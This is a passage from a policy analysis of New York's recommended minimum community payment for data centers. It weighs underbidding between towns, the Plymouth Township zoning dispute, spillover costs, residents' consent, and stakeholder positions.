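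A town willing to host a data center should be able to ask for more money when approved sites are scarce. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* cites early market commentary that fully approved sites are becoming more valuable, which suggests that a developer would pay more for the approvals.

Communities still compete for data centers. A developer needs only one willing town with enough power, and Genesee County's leaders continue to defend tax breaks by arguing that another community would offer them.

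### Whether a voluntary minimum can hold

The third premise is the weakest, because a voluntary minimum still leaves towns a reason to underbid. Suppose two towns have equally good sites for a 100 MW data center that would cost either one $20 million to host. If both ask for the $100 million benchmark, each has an even chance of gaining $80 million, or $40 million on average. If one asks for $90 million instead, it gets the project for certain and gains $70 million.

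More generally, if both towns ask for *P* and hosting costs *c*, a town does better by cutting its price by *d* whenever

*d* < (*P* − *c*) / 2.

In the example, a town benefits from offering any discount smaller than $40 million. The other town can then cut its own price, and repeated cuts push the payment toward $20 million. A binding minimum of $100 million would stop this, provided the developer could still afford to build.

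Differences between sites help a town get the recommended price. If building a 100 MW data center in one town would save the developer $50 million in grid connection costs, that town can hold out for $100 million unless the competing town asks for less than $50 million. The published figure also makes a low price embarrassing. Residents of a town that accepted $30 million could see that it got less than a third of what the state recommends, as long as both numbers are public. But a board that badly needs revenue may accept a low price anyway.

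The benchmark is easiest to defend when few other towns are competing for the data center, but that is also when a town needs it least. It seems more useful as information than as protection against towns underbidding each other.

A state can require data centers to negotiate a payment without setting the amount. Connecticut makes qualified data centers negotiate a fee agreement with the host municipality, according to Issues in Science and Technology. This requirement keeps a developer from skipping the payment, though a town could still agree to a very small one.

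### Plymouth Township's 43 demands

A well-prepared list of demands can do little for a town with weak legal powers, as Plymouth Township, Pennsylvania, shows. The developer Brian O'Neill wants to put a 2 million-square-foot data center in a closed steel mill there. The township answered with nine pages of 43 demands covering noise, light, air pollution, water, power, taxes and decommissioning, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pennsylvania town lists 43 specific demands to approve new AI data center*. One would ban the data center from drawing water from the Schuylkill River or discharging into it.

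O'Neill's lawyer withdrew the first application over legal issues in November 2025, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported at the time. O'Neill refiled in May 2026, and the township wrote its demands in response to that application, according to WHYY's *‘We will not be bullied’*. Tom's Hardware later wrote that he canceled his application and filed a new one in response to the demands, but local reporting puts both steps before them. In July, O'Neill kept the application active and added a legal challenge to the zoning ordinance.

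The two sides also disagree about the negotiations. Council chair Lynne Viscio said O'Neill had rejected the township's safeguards and was "throwing a tantrum". O'Neill called the accusations against him "a bold-faced lie" and said he had agreed to "the majority" of the conditions, according to *In Montco data center fight, local officials say a developer has ‘bullied’* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The proposal was still pending in early November, according to *Suburban Philadelphians Are Fighting Against Data Centers. Can They Win?* (Philadelphia Magazine, 2026).

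O'Neill's challenge relies on a Pennsylvania rule that a municipality may not exclude a lawful land use entirely. The township's zoning does not list data centers as a permitted use in its heavy industrial district, although a developer can apply for an exception. WHYY's *Plymouth Township, Conshohocken-area residents shout, boo, as hearing for data center begins* reports that O'Neill argues this is exclusionary. An independent zoning board will decide on the exception, not the council that wrote the demands.

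New York courts have not imposed an equivalent rule for commercial uses, so Plymouth's experience is mainly a warning for New York towns whose codes already permit data centers.

### A minimum that becomes a maximum

Once a state publishes a number, a developer can offer exactly that amount and call anything higher unreasonable. The state's wording, "at least" $1 million, is supposed to prevent this, but "at least" is easily left out. In WAMC's account of an October campaign event, Hochul suggested that companies should pay $1 million per megawatt, with no mention of a minimum.

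Supporters can reply that even a maximum of $1 million per megawatt would be a large improvement, since no known data center deal comes near that rate. The objection to a maximum will become more serious if the state never updates the figure. At 3 percent inflation, $1 million in 2036 will buy what about $744,000 buys today. The coverage mentions no schedule for revising the figure.

A money target might also displace requests for other benefits. *NY Doesn't Need a Moratorium to Say No to Data Centers* (Simpson, 2026), by the head of the Syracuse business group CenterState CEO, proposes making some of a data center's computing power available to local governments, universities and small businesses. Town of Lysander committee members had a similar idea for town projects and local startups. A developer could refuse such a request by arguing that it had already met the benchmark. A town can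 reasonably answer that the payment was never supposed to cover everything, since the framework treats several commitments separately from the fund.

### Developers that choose other states

President Trump called Hochul's pause on data centers a "terrible decision" that would send jobs and tax revenue elsewhere, according to WSHU's *Hochul pushes back as Trump blasts her data center moratorium* (2026). Julie Samuels of the trade group Tech:NYC said a one-year pause was "far too long" and would encourage companies to move their investments. The plumbers' and pipefitters' union said the pause "kills good-paying union jobs", WAMC reported in July.

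These critics were talking about the pause. The recommended payment, at roughly 2 to 10 percent of construction cost, is a much smaller obstacle than a pause, and a town can accept less to keep a project it wants.

The objection is strongest for towns that have lost their main employer. Schmidt (2026), in *No Free Ride*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, gives the example of Jay, Maine, a town of about 4,600 people that lost a fifth of its tax base when its largest paper mill closed. Jay then secured a $550 million data center, which should bring more than 100 permanent jobs, and Governor Janet Mills vetoed a statewide moratorium partly to protect the project.

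A New York town in Jay's position would be sensible to accept less than the benchmark if it would otherwise lose the data center. Letting towns accept less answers this objection, but it also lets them underbid one another, and the next developer could point to the lower price.

Hochul also argues that New York cannot supply power to every project anyway. At a July roundtable, she said that if she powered all of the more than 30 proposals before the state, "you would not be able to turn on the lights tomorrow", according to BTPM (2026). She was exaggerating, but the grid operator does forecast a shortfall, so losing some projects would hurt the state less than Trump suggests.

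Developers may also find fewer other places to build. On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them, The National Law Review reports. The most common type of measure capped power demand, typically at 25 MW.

### Costs outside the host town

The benchmark money goes to the host community, but some of the harm falls on people who live elsewhere. At STAMP, the host is the town of Alabama, but the Tonawanda Seneca Nation's reservation is next door. *The many costs of proposed data center* (Heaney, 2025) reports that members of the Nation hunt and grow medicinal plants in the nearby Big Woods and worry that constant humming will scare off the deer. Nothing in the coverage suggests that the framework would give the Nation a share of the payment.

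Electricity customers are the largest group outside the negotiation. *Kathy Hochul's Monster Data Center*, from the environmental coalition NY Renews, argues that the STAMP project would raise electricity rates and increase air pollution downstate. According to The Indian Express, Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud division, calls the claim that data centers drive up power costs "misleading" because utilities' equipment was already overdue for an upgrade. Garman has a point about old equipment, but when supply is short, a large new customer can raise prices even if it pays for its own connection.

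The state plans to handle these costs through grid charges. That division is right if the charges cover the full cost, but the state is still working on them. Virginia has chosen a tax on data centers' electricity use, which Schmidt reports should raise $600 million a year. A state can spend that money on anyone the data centers affect. A New York host town could share its payment with its neighbors, but it has no financial reason to.

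### Payment and consent

The last objection is that a large payment may persuade officials to approve a project that residents do not want. The Los Angeles Times reports that some critics call such payments "bribes". Sam Burleigh, who helped start a group opposing a potential Amazon-backed project in Pennsylvania, described the company's promises as an attempt to "break through" resistance.

In Portland, the hope of tax revenue alone divided officials from residents before anyone mentioned a community payment. The Post-Journal's *Request to rescind Portland resolution ignored* (2026) reports that at least a dozen people attended each of four meetings to protest the board's resolution, and that a request to rescind it went unanswered. The protesters may not represent most of the town, but an offer of several hundred million dollars would make it harder for the board to listen to them.

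Hochul replies that data centers should go only to communities that want them. But a town board decides whether the community wants one, and the coverage describes no test of residents' support. A local vote would be the obvious test, though New York towns generally can't hold one unless state law authorizes it.

National polls suggest that such votes would often go against the developer:

| Poll | Date | Result |
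|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | "recent" on September 15, 2026 | one in three approve of the fast pace of construction; most would oppose a data center in their own community |
| Heatmap | August 2026 | 75 percent oppose data center development in their neighborhoods |
| Quinnipiac | October 2026 | 71 percent would oppose an AI data center in their community, up from 65 percent in March |

CNA's report on the Reuters/Ipsos poll gives no exact date, sample size or question wording, so the poll is hard to compare with the other two. None of the reported results covers New York separately or shows whether a payment would change people's minds. A resident who opposes data centers in general might accept one that paid for a new water system.

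The New York Public Interest Research Group (NYPIRG) argues that Hochul's "overwhelming" reelection on an anti-data center platform "proves New Yorkers are largely in opposition" to expansion, according to WRVO's *Speakers discuss AI data centers, battery-storage systems at Syracuse event* (2026). The election is weak evidence of such opposition because voters had many other reasons to choose a governor, and Hochul's platform would allow data centers in willing towns.

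A town can reduce the problem by first compensating the people closest to the site. Lysander's committee counted ten homes within 1,000 feet of the proposed project. It wanted the developer to offer to buy homes near the site at fair market value, with no obligation for owners to sell. If those ten homes were worth $400,000 each, buying them all would cost $4 million, or 4 percent of the benchmark for a 100 MW data center. Owners who declined would still live beside the project, but they would have more choice than a payment to the town gives them.

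### Where the parties stand

Most of the public argument has been about the pause, so several groups have clear views on whether to build data centers but have said little about the $1 million figure.

| Party | Whether to pause | What host communities should get |
|---|---|---|
| Hochul and Empire State Development | yes, for up to a year | at least $1 million per megawatt, in willing towns |
| CenterState CEO | no | an "explicit, enforceable" framework; present benefits are often "woefully insufficient" |
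| Third Way | no | negotiated benefits, with clear rules on who pays for the grid |
| Tech:NYC | a year is too long | supports addressing community impacts; no published view on the figure |
| NYPIRG | opposes large AI data centers | lower energy bills and more battery storage |
| Supporters of the legislature's bill | yes, from a lower size threshold | benefits required by law |
| Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft | Amazon warns against moratoriums | their own local programs; no published view on the figure |

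CenterState CEO and Third Way agree with the governor that towns need a better deal, but both want firmer rules than a voluntary guide. Simpson would require new data centers to add generation to match their demand or reduce other loads on the grid. Schmidt writes that companies' voluntary commitments to protect ratepayers "are no substitute for clear rules", and the same argument applies to a payment that a developer can refuse.

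Supporters of a stricter halt have mostly treated the governor's order as a partial victory. Assemblymember Anna Kelles, who sponsors the legislature's bill, called it "a step in the right direction" in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*. Public Citizen's *New York Governor Hochul’s Data Center Moratorium Omits Stronger Climate Provisions* criticizes the order for leaving out the bill's requirement that large data centers run on 90 percent renewable energy by 2040, an omission that a community payment would not address.

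When the framework came out, Amazon, Meta and Google did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, and Microsoft declined to comment. They later promised local money and less secrecy without mentioning New York's benchmark. OpenAI has also pledged not to use nondisclosure agreements, according to a headline listed in Marketplace's *Can communities and data centers find common ground?* (2026). The companies may see little reason to dispute the recommendation publicly because they can reject it privately.

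### The figure in use since September

By early December, no press account had described a New York town using the benchmark in a negotiation. Its most prominent use was at Hochul's campaign event in Dutchess County on October 7, where no developer was making an offer.

The recommended payment for a 300 MW data center proposed in the Town of Tonawanda, near Buffalo, would be $300 million, but Supervisor John Flynn welcomed the permit pause as a chance to do more research, BTPM reported in July. Lysander has a wish list, but it is still unclear whether residents want a data center at all. Johanna Bock, co-director of the group Citizens for Lysander, spoke against large data centers at NYPIRG's event on November 19.

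Less than three months is a short time for negotiations, which often take place in private, so the lack of a public example is only weak evidence that towns are ignoring the figure. An effect would be clearest at STAMP, but Stream's known offer there is still about 6 percent of the benchmark, and the coverage does not report local officials using the state's figure to ask for more.
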